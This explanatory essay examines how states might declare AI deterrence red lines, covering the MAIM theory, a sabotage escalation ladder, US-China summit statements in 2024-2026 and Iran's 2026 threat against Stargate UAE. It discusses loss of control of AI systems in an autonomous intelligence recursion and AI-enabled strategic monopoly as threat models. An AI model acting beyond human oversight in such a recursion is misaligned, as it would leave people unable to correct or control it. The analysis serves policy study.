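# How states could declare deterrence thresholds for AI to their rivals

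## What a deterrence threshold for AI would be

A deterrence threshold for artificial intelligence is a point in a rival's AI development at which a state says it will respond, or privately intends to respond, with sabotage, force or other pressure. Diplomats and journalists usually call it a red line. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, and since 2025 a fairly small group of strategists and AI researchers has argued over whether it fits the competition between the United States and China to build more capable AI. No government had publicly declared such a threshold by December 2026. One side may have warned the other privately, but neither has disclosed such a warning.

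### Threats and what stands behind them

Deterring a rival means persuading it not to start something, by making it expect to regret the attempt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines deterrence more loosely, as "the process of shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior." That definition also covers compellence, the economist Thomas Schelling's word for a threat meant to make a rival stop or undo what it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder, because the rival has to back down where others can see it, while a deterred rival can pretend it never meant to act. A threshold for AI deters if a state sets it some way ahead of the large systems that laboratories are training now, but the same threshold becomes compellence if the state announces it after laboratories have passed it.

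Every threshold needs a trigger, the observable act or condition that counts as crossing it. It also needs some connection to what the state would really do. Here strategists use a distinction from the 1950s between declaratory policy, which is what a state says about when and how it would use force, and action policy, which is what it plans and has the means to do. Paul Nitze, who had directed the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff, separated the two in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1956. He defined action policy as the guidelines that will in fact govern a state's conduct, and declaratory policy as statements that aim at a political or psychological effect.

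In January 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced the doctrine that became known as "massive retaliation", under which the United States might answer even a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Nitze was in the room and, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, thought such a blanket threat was not credible, because the American near-monopoly on deliverable atomic bombs had not stopped Stalin from approving the invasion of South Korea.

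A state can declare a new strategy without changing its war plans, or plan to use a weapon without declaring whether it would. In May 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told NATO ministers that the United States was moving to a "controlled and flexible" nuclear strategy, but Francis Gavin points out in *Must We Mean What We Say?* (War on the Rocks) that the actual war plan barely changed through the Kennedy and Johnson years. Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, describes NSC-30, a top-secret Truman administration memorandum of September 1948 that told the military to plan for using atomic weapons but advised against declaring in advance whether the president would use them. Njolstad also divides a state's actions into what it buys, how it deploys its forces and how it plans to use them, and these can be inconsistent. Truman, for example, kept the size of the stockpile from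 his own planners, who drew up war plans with more targets than there were bombs.

A state could make its declaration more credible by tying it to its military plans. A 2009 column on Arms Control Wonk argued that a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first should be issued as an executive order, which military planners would have to work from, because declarations are more credible when more than reputation backs them.

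It is easy to imagine a gap like Truman's for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on its data centres, the warehouses of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI systems. A state could therefore have an action policy against a rival's AI without having said anything about it.

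### Why a state might want a threshold

The argument for threatening a rival's AI project begins with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known version is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. Suppose a company builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become very large.

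A rival would have reason to fear such a lead. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can subdue other states but their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", in which those deterrents fail too. AI might create a strategic monopoly if it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence reliable. States have considered drastic steps over smaller threats, as when the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

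Whether AI could confer that much power is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI may take years or decades to spread through economies, as electricity and the internet did. But a threshold depends on what a government fears, and Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

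The other fear is that nobody would control the resulting AI systems. Researchers cannot yet reliably make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, and in a recursion each generation of systems would design the next with little human oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with present safeguards. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

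Both fears lead states to see a rival's project as a threat, one if it succeeds and the other if it fails. A rival could try to ease the first fear by promising not to exploit its lead, although Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that the United States could say or do anything beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Such a promise would not ease the fear of lost control, because good intentions do not rule out an accident. Allies have reason to share that fear, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even they would be gravely concerned if a state began a recursion.

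### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang turned these fears into a theory of deterrence in March 2025. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state does not bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. Rivals can do this by several means, which escalate in severity.

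| Rung | What the attacking state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages; gets into their phones and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI); quietly spoils training runs; makes chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables data centres or the power plants that feed them; deletes code |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants |
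| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres at once; threatens things unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to "clarify the escalation ladder", so that each side knows the other is ready to sabotage AI projects and recognizes sabotage when it happens. Suppose the cooling fails at a large data centre during a crisis over Taiwan. If the owner's government knows that its rival treats such sabotage as a limited measure against AI projects, it has some reason not to read the failure as the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres far from cities, not to fortify them, and to accept inspections that would distinguish a "destabilizing" project from one that merely serves consumers.

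There is some tension in this advice. Covert sabotage works partly because the victim cannot be sure it happened. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the prospect of losing the project deters a rival even if it could not identify the attacker. That may be so, but an attack cannot show a rival that it has gone too far if the rival does not notice the attack.

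The ladder is also incomplete because it ranks responses but barely specifies which conduct should trigger each one, and "destabilizing AI project" has no agreed definition. In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja proposed drawing the line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs is autonomously engineering the next generation. They conceded that a threat tied to a term as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) would not shape a rival's expectations.

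MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and a reader can accept one without the other. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it "already describes the strategic picture" between AI powers. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tested the forecast by estimating the chance of each of three steps, for a case in which the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened too, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the whole forecast can be unlikely even if each step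 is more likely than not.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing, but they warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain as a deterrent. It is unclear whether one nuclear power would believe such a threat from another.

### Forbidding use and forbidding construction

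A nuclear threat usually forbids using a weapon, so a rival with thousands of warheads can comply by leaving them where they are. A threshold on AI development would forbid building something. Complying would require more of the rival, because it would have to keep forgoing work that earns its companies money and may improve its medicine and its army.

The threat has to arrive earlier too. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation: strike, and the survivors will strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, shows what that does to the temptation to attack. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that a first strike disarms the other side, D the damage if it does not, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. If waiting means survival, which the model scores as zero, a first strike pays only when V exceeds

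V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 when the chance of success is one in two, and more than 910 when it is one in ten. As π approaches zero, no prize is large enough. This protection disappears in the paper's model of a race to AGI, because the winner dominates completely. The loser has nothing left to retaliate with, and waiting no longer means survival. The result depends on the assumption of total dominance, which Fearon and others reject. But if that assumption holds even roughly, a threat to respond after a rival has succeeded is worthless, so the threat must be to respond at an earlier stage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this. They write that MAIM is preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than to the standoff with Moscow.

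Iran is the closer precedent, but a government knows roughly what a bomb is, whereas AI capability grows by degrees. Delaney points out that the danger to China depends on the size of the gap and begins at no particular level. The United States could also enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, he adds, never giving China an obvious moment to act. Even the start of a recursion may be hard to identify. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies.

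Rivals also cannot see much of the work. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it. The Modern War Institute essay expects no equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence. How serious this problem is depends partly on how exact the threshold has to be.

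A warning to a government about AI may also concern conduct that the government does not direct or fully know about. The American state ran the Manhattan Project, but private companies lead AI development, and some of them publish their models for anyone to use. Hendrycks and Khoja grant that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change as officials grasp the stakes. Until it does, a state that bombed a company's data centre would look like the aggressor. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between rivals, which may make lower steps on the escalation ladder, such as these, easier to threaten openly than higher ones, such as bombing.

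### What a government would have to choose

A government that wanted to deter a rival's AI project could still say nothing, as NSC-30 recommended for the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja think the government could use early, limited attacks to show the rival that it had crossed a line, if talk had failed.

If the government declares a threshold, it has to decide how exact to be. An exact trigger might be a figure for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A vague one might be "any attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI". Strategists use the term "calculated ambiguity" for deliberate vagueness about the trigger, the response or both. It makes the rival unsure how far it can safely go and gives the declaring state room to hold back.

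The government must also choose its audience. A public statement reaches voters, allies and the state's own laboratories as well as the rival. A private warning reaches fewer people and makes it easier for either side to back down. The government can also use both, with a vague statement in public and an exact warning in private.

Finally, a state can declare a threshold alone or try to agree on one with others, including the rival. It can make a vague threat without anyone's consent, but an exact joint threshold requires a shared definition and some way to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from outside government, goes about as far toward such a threshold as anyone has. It provides for "Protective Actions" against states that pursue superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as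 a last resort. The paper acknowledges that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit. It makes the provision explicit because clear incentives are expected to work better and written conditions may make it harder for a state to misuse.

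## The parts of a declaration, and what governments have said so far

A declaration of a threshold has several parts, and a government can be exact about one while leaving another vague or missing. The five most important are the trigger, the response, the addressee, the assurance and the authority of the speaker. Checking for them helps distinguish a declaration from the stern statements about AI that officials often make without threatening anyone.

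### Five parts

Suppose China wanted to stop American companies from beginning an intelligence recursion. An invented declaration might read:

> If an American company lets AI systems design and train their successors without human approval, China will disable the data centres doing the work. We address this to the government of the United States, which is responsible for companies on its soil. China will leave alone any data centre where people still direct the research, and will end its action when the company stops. The General Secretary has approved this statement and the armed forces have their orders.

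The trigger is letting AI systems design and train their successors without human approval. A trigger has to be something the rival can choose not to do and the declaring state can find out about. This one meets the first requirement better than the second, since China would need to know who approves what inside a private company. "If American AI becomes a danger to the world" would be a poor trigger because the two governments might never agree on whether it had happened.

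The response is to disable the data centres. China could instead have written "grave consequences" and left Washington to guess whether that meant a cyberattack or a missile. If it had mentioned no consequence, the statement would have been an appeal or a principle, however firm the wording.

China addresses the American government rather than the company. The company can halt its own training run, but it cannot answer for its competitors and does not command the forces that might retaliate. If the data centre were in a third country, that country's government would also have reason to want a warning, since the damage would be on its territory.

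The assurance is the promise to leave supervised research alone. Without it, American officials might conclude that China meant to attack their data centres eventually whatever they did, and that they would gain nothing by complying. The promise to end the action when the company stops gives the company a reason to comply even after it has crossed the line.

The declaration gets its authority from the General Secretary's approval, because the speaker must be able to commit the people who would carry out the threat. The same words from a retired officer on television would show only that someone in Beijing holds this view. The mention of orders also ties the declaration to action policy, much as an executive order would tie a nuclear pledge to the war plans.

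A threat can work without all five parts. When Dulles announced massive retaliation, he had a response and plenty of authority but only a vague trigger, and a government may leave one part vague on purpose. The test therefore identifies what a statement leaves out, not how well it would deter. To count as an AI threshold, a statement must also have a trigger that concerns the rival's AI. A threat to bomb a data centre in response to an invasion would be an ordinary military threat, because its trigger is the invasion.

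### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The words come from the American readout, the summary that a government publishes after a meeting, which Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

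Both leaders spoke for their countries, so the authority could hardly be higher. The sentence also identifies conduct to avoid, namely letting a machine decide whether to launch. But it attaches no consequence, so if one side automated its launch decisions, the other would have a grievance but no stated response. The agreement is more like an exchange of assurances that people will keep making this decision.

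The commitment also restricts one use of AI, not its development, so either country could train the most capable system in the world and still comply. Even within the nuclear field, the commitment is narrow. Both militaries are bringing AI into their wider decision-making, which Lonergan regards as a new and potentially destabilizing risk. An officer could make the final decision personally but rely on an AI system's account of what the enemy was doing.

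### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the first meeting, they agreed that their governments would talk about AI, as China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Shortly before the Washington visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump seemed less keen on anything new. On the day of the main talks, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

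The American and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". This agreement is item seven in the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A separate paragraph records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

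This agreement does not forbid either country from doing anything with AI, and it threatens no consequences. Lonergan points out that it has no enforcement or verification, and would not restrain either side's innovation or change the balance of AI power between them. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. That seems right, and Bessent described the dialogue in roughly the same way on 10 November, when he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

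The incident channel also needs a threshold, the point at which an incident is serious enough to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Crossing this threshold would lead only to a message, but as with a deterrence threshold, somebody has to define the AI event that counts. The governments had not published such a definition even for incident reporting.

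### "Minimum guardrails"

After meeting Xi for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that "we didn't get into the definition". These quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and may not be word for word. It quotes Trump calling the trade relationship "very unbalanced", while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) has "very lopsided", which suggests that BigGo Finance's version was translated into another language and back.

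Whatever the exact words, an undefined guardrail cannot serve as a trigger, because neither government's officials could tell from it which training run or use of a model would break the understanding. On the same day, Trump also told a different audience that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches, with Xi calling for the technology to remain under human control. Trump's two remarks can be reconciled, since "minimum" guardrails might fall well short of strong regulation, but a Chinese official would still have learned very little from them about what the United States would tolerate.

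The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The next sentence, on Taiwan, is much sharper: the American side should "do the right thing" and avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship. That warning is vague, but it has an addressee, some conduct to avoid and a hint of what would follow. The sentence on AI is a call for both countries to act together, with no hint of a penalty for either.

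Bessent gave a third account in a CNBC television interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act autonomously "for major military actions". SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.

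If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the one of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how far beyond, because Bessent used two phrases of very different scope in one sentence. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing where to fly, while "major military actions" might cover little more than the opening of a campaign. Having a human "involved" is also weaker than having a human decide. So far the agreement is known only from one government's description of a conversation, and the Chinese summary of the meeting does not mention it. Bessent runs the Treasury and has no command over the armed forces, but he led the preparatory talks, so his account should not be dismissed.

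Like the 2024 statement, it concerns how a military uses AI and sets no penalty for a breach. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States should respond to "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks by keeping its laboratories' technological lead. That policy aims to stay ahead of a rival's AI and does not threaten anyone's data centres.

### What Chinese leaders have warned about

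Chinese leaders have talked about losing control of AI more openly than Trump has, so it makes sense to look for a threshold in their speeches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects such statements in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026 Xi told a world AI forum that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, restating Xi's position, added that some AI models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure and that countries must face such risks squarely.

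These statements identify a danger that could become a trigger, and a Chinese threshold might well begin with loss of control. But Xi addresses everyone, including China, and the remedies he proposes are cooperation and domestic law. He does not say what China would do if an American company lost control of an AI system or seemed about to.

Longer official documents are similar on this subject. China's 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and damage "global strategic balance and stability". This comes close to the idea of a destabilizing AI project, but it only describes a risk. China's most recent five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", which sets a goal for China but no limit on other countries. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is a similar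 remark from the American side. An adviser in either capital could infer from such lines that the rival cares intensely about who leads and might act if it fell too far behind, but the lines themselves contain no such threat.

### Iran and the Stargate data centre

Iran has come closer than either power to the form of a deterrent declaration. It did so during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, after it had attacked data centres.

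On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks disrupted banks, ride-hailing apps and payment services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI's $30B UAE data center, threatens 'total destruction' in warning* describes missile strikes and also reports damage to Oracle facilities in Dubai. Cloud companies spread customers' data over separate "availability zones" so that one failure does not take everything down. Iran hit two zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual backups failed and businesses had to move their data out of the Gulf.

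Hendrycks and colleagues place strikes on data centres near the top of their escalation ladder for sabotage between AI powers. Iran carried out such strikes during a war, against computers that ran banking and taxis, and not because of a dispute over AI development. It then widened its list of targets to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, according to a March assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cited in Small Wars Journal.

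On 3 April, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general and spokesman of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, threatened an AI facility in a video. Its closing sequence zoomed in from space on a patch of desert in Abu Dhabi that looks empty on Google Maps, with a caption saying, in effect, that nothing stays hidden from Iran even if Google conceals it. The video then switched to a night-vision style view of the site, Stargate UAE, a $30 billion campus of about 19 square kilometres. The campus was then under construction for a consortium that includes OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. Ynetnews describes it as the largest deployment of American AI infrastructure outside the United States.

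Zolfaghari stated the response explicitly, promising "total and complete destruction" to a broad class of targets, including Israel's power stations and communications technology and similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The spoken text did not name Stargate, but the pictures singled it out. The threat was easy to believe because Iran had hit comparable buildings a month earlier. Small Wars Journal cites Dennis Murphy, a researcher at Georgia Tech, who called commercial data centres "large, relatively fragile" and noted that they lack their own air defences.

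The trigger was much less clear. Trump had threatened to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination works, and Small Wars Journal interprets the trigger as an actual attack on them. In Ynetnews's wording, one passage promises a decisive response to "any damage" to Iran's power infrastructure, while another begins "If the United States continues its threats regarding Iran's power plants". Under the second passage, Trump would meet the condition just by repeating his threat, even if he bombed nothing. If Iran then did nothing, he would have reason to discount the rest of Iran's threat too.

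Either way, the trigger did not depend on what anyone built or ran at Stargate. The United States could have met Iran's condition while the consortium finished the campus and trained the world's most capable model there, and OpenAI abandoning the project would not have met it. Iran was threatening a valuable building to protect its electricity supply. This is retaliation of the familiar Cold War kind, and it avoids the hardest problem in an AI threshold, because states can tell whether a power plant has been blown up without having to define superintelligence.

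The addressee was the United States, but much of the burden of an attack would have fallen on the Emirates, which own part of the project and would have to defend it. Any AI threshold that covers American data centres abroad would involve host countries in the same way.

Zolfaghari gave no explicit assurance. A conditional threat usually implies one, in this case that Stargate would be safe if the power plants were. The strikes of 1 March showed that Iran was able and willing to carry out its threat, but also that it would attack data centres without waiting for this particular condition. An official in Abu Dhabi or Washington could reasonably have doubted that restraint would keep Stargate safe. The threat had considerable authority because a spokesman of the Revolutionary Guards speaks for an organization with drones and missiles to use, though Iran's head of state did not deliver it himself.

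It is unclear whether the video deterred anything. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi*, recorded no attack on the campus at the time of the threat, and Small Wars Journal was already writing about a ceasefire on 9 April. A ceasefire would explain why the campus was still standing then, whether or not the video had any effect.

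### The result

None of these statements has all five parts. The American and Chinese statements all lack a response. Iran's includes one, but its trigger is not about AI.

| Statement | Trigger | Response | Addressee | Assurance | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Machines deciding on nuclear use | None | Each other | Mutual pledge of human control | Both leaders |
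| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | None; "incident" undefined | None | Each other | None | Both governments |
| Trump, 19 November 2026 | None; "guardrails" undefined | None | Television audience | None | US president |
| Bessent, 20 November 2026 | Major military action with no human involved | None | Television audience | Mutual pledge, in the American account only | US Treasury secretary |
| Xi, July 2026 | Loss of control, as a general danger | None | All countries | None | China's leader |
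| Iran, April 2026 | Threats to or attacks on Iranian power plants | Destruction of the facility | United States | Implied at most | Revolutionary Guard spokesman |

This result is based mainly on public statements by leaders and senior officials at and around their meetings. The American and Chinese governments also published longer strategy documents in 2025 and 2026, and a threat in one of them would change the result. That is possible but not very likely, because a government that wanted to deter a rival would have little reason to put its threat where the rival might overlook it.

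## How a declared threat works on a rival

The hypothetical Chinese declaration would work only if American officials preferred stopping the recursion to continuing it and risking an attack. Deterrence theorists write this choice as an inequality, which leaves out a great deal but shows which parts of the choice a declaration can change.

### The rival's gamble

Suppose a successful recursion is worth 100 to the United States, sabotage would cost it 50, and stopping is worth 20, because American companies would keep their existing models and their supervised research. The units are arbitrary. Let p be the chance, as American officials see it, that China responds and wrecks the project. Carrying on is then worth

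100(1 − p) − 50p = 100 − 150p

Officials will stop if this comes to less than 20, which happens when p is more than 80/150, or about 0.53. In general, if success is worth W, sabotage costs C and stopping is worth S, the threat deters when

p > (W − S) / (W + C)

To wreck the project, China has to detect the recursion, decide to attack and succeed. American officials might put the chance of detection at 0.8, the chance that China would attack once it knew at 0.7, and the chance that the attack would work at 0.9. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.50 that China wrecks the project. Continuing the project is then worth about 24, slightly more than stopping, so deterrence fails.

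Of these three numbers, a declaration can directly change only China's perceived willingness to attack. It does not improve China's spying or its malicious software. In this example, perceived willingness has to rise only from 0.7 to about 0.74 for the threat to work, and a clear statement from the General Secretary might well achieve that. But if the chance of detection were 0.5, the threat would fail even if American officials were certain that China would attack a recursion it knew about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that both countries are prone to misjudge each other's AI development, either by missing a real advance or by mistaking ordinary work for a threat.

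These are all American estimates, and they may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller stresses the gap between strategic reality and what leaders believe. If China had excellent spies and the United States did not know it, the spies would help China attack but would not deter the recursion.

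### What an assurance is worth

The calculation so far assumes that China leaves the United States alone if the company stops. If American officials instead see a 0.3 chance that China will attack anyway, with the same loss of 50, stopping is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50, or −1. The required chance of an effective response then rises to 0.67, and the required willingness to about 0.94. At a 0.4 chance of attack after stopping, the required willingness reaches 1, and above that chance no threat of this kind could work.

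A threatening speech can therefore defeat its own purpose, if it makes China seem hostile enough to attack whatever happens.

The table shows how the requirement changes under other assumptions. The chance of detection stays at 0.8 and the chance that an attack works stays at 0.9 in every row except the last.

| Change to the example | Chance of an effective response needed | Willingness needed |
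|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Stopping is worth 40, not 20 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Sabotage costs 100, not 50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| China may attack after a stop (0.3) | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Success is worth 200, not 100 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Success is worth 1,000, not 100 | 0.93 | Impossible |
| An attack works with a chance of 0.65, not 0.9 | 0.53 | Impossible |

With these numbers, raising the value of compliance to the rival by 20 helps as much as doubling the damage. China could raise that value by offering to share some benefit of AI or by accepting a similar limit on its own companies.

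The rows in which success is worth more pose a problem for MAIM, because the dominance it is meant to prevent is an enormous prize, and the larger the prize, the harder it is to deter anyone from seeking it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes this objection. If success were worth 1,000 and China were certain to attack a recursion it detected, sabotage would have to do about 360 in harm to the United States, rather than 50, to deter it. Wrecking one project is unlikely to do that much harm, so China would have to threaten harm to things unrelated to AI. MIRI calls this a move from deterrence by denial, where the attempt fails, to deterrence by punishment, where the attempt leaves the rival worse off even if it succeeds. It considers punishment much more dangerous.

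Leaders do not always choose the option with the better average outcome. MIRI notes that states are often risk-averse and might decline a gamble that looks favourable, though fear of losing to a rival could also make them more willing to take risks.

### How words gain credibility

A declaration alone doesn't show a rival whether a state would attack, because a state that never would could publish the same one. Thomas Schelling's answer was commitment, which means visibly giving up the option to retreat. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who sees the other throw the steering wheel out of the window has to swerve to avoid a crash.

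Governments almost never give up control so completely, but they can make it politically damaging for themselves to back down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a political penalty for making a threat and not carrying it out, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. An irresolute leader therefore has reason to back down early, so each leader learns something about the other's resolve when the other does not.

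Audience costs can also change what a leader wants to do. Suppose China's leaders rate the harm from attacking at 60 and the harm from allowing the recursion at 50. They would prefer to allow it, so a threat to attack would be a bluff. If they also expected retreating from a public threat to damage their standing by 15, the harm from inaction would rise to 65 and they would attack. American officials who understood this would have reason to believe the threat. But an American president may have promised just as publicly never to give in to blackmail. If both leaders commit themselves before either knows how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither wanted at the start.

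Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this method tying hands and contrasted it with sinking costs, which means spending heavily in advance, for example on mobilizing troops. A government that never meant to fight would be less likely to spend the money. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war. The absence of bluffing depends on treating the two kinds of signal separately. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible again when one signal has both effects.

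A state that plans to use sabotage will find it particularly difficult to sink costs in public. China could parade missiles, but if it showed how it would break into an American data centre, the owner would fix the weakness. China could more easily send costly signals of restraint, such as limits on its own laboratories, but these would support its assurance more than its threat. For threats on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, a state has to rely largely on words and its reputation.

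### What happens to leaders who back down

Political scientists have tested whether audience costs exist by asking people to judge imaginary leaders. Michael Tomz, in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country invades another. In one version the president stays out, and in another the president threatens to push the invader back but then does nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, although the outcome abroad was the same. Many respondents explained their disapproval by citing inconsistency or damaged credibility, as the theory predicts.

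This comparison mixes two complaints, because the president who bluffs has also made a threat, and some people dislike threats. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) designed an experiment to separate the inconsistency cost of saying one thing and doing another from the "belligerence cost" of threatening force in the first place. They concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. Hawks tend to mind inconsistency, while doves worry about belligerence at least as much as inconsistency.

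A leader who threatens a rival's data centres incurs the belligerence cost on making the threat and does not recover it by carrying the threat out. It therefore works like a sunk cost, which may show that the leader is serious but gives no extra reason to attack later. Most people still regard training an AI model as ordinary business, so the belligerence cost of declaring a first AI threshold could be fairly high.

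The inconsistency cost, meaning the approval a leader loses by not following through on a threat, makes the leader attack only if fighting would lose less approval. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticized earlier work for comparing leaders who back down only with leaders who stay out, and not with leaders who fight. If voters dislike a war more than a retreat, the leader still has reason to retreat. Trager found that backing down can lose a leader enough approval, relative to fighting, to make a threat credible, but only in some circumstances.

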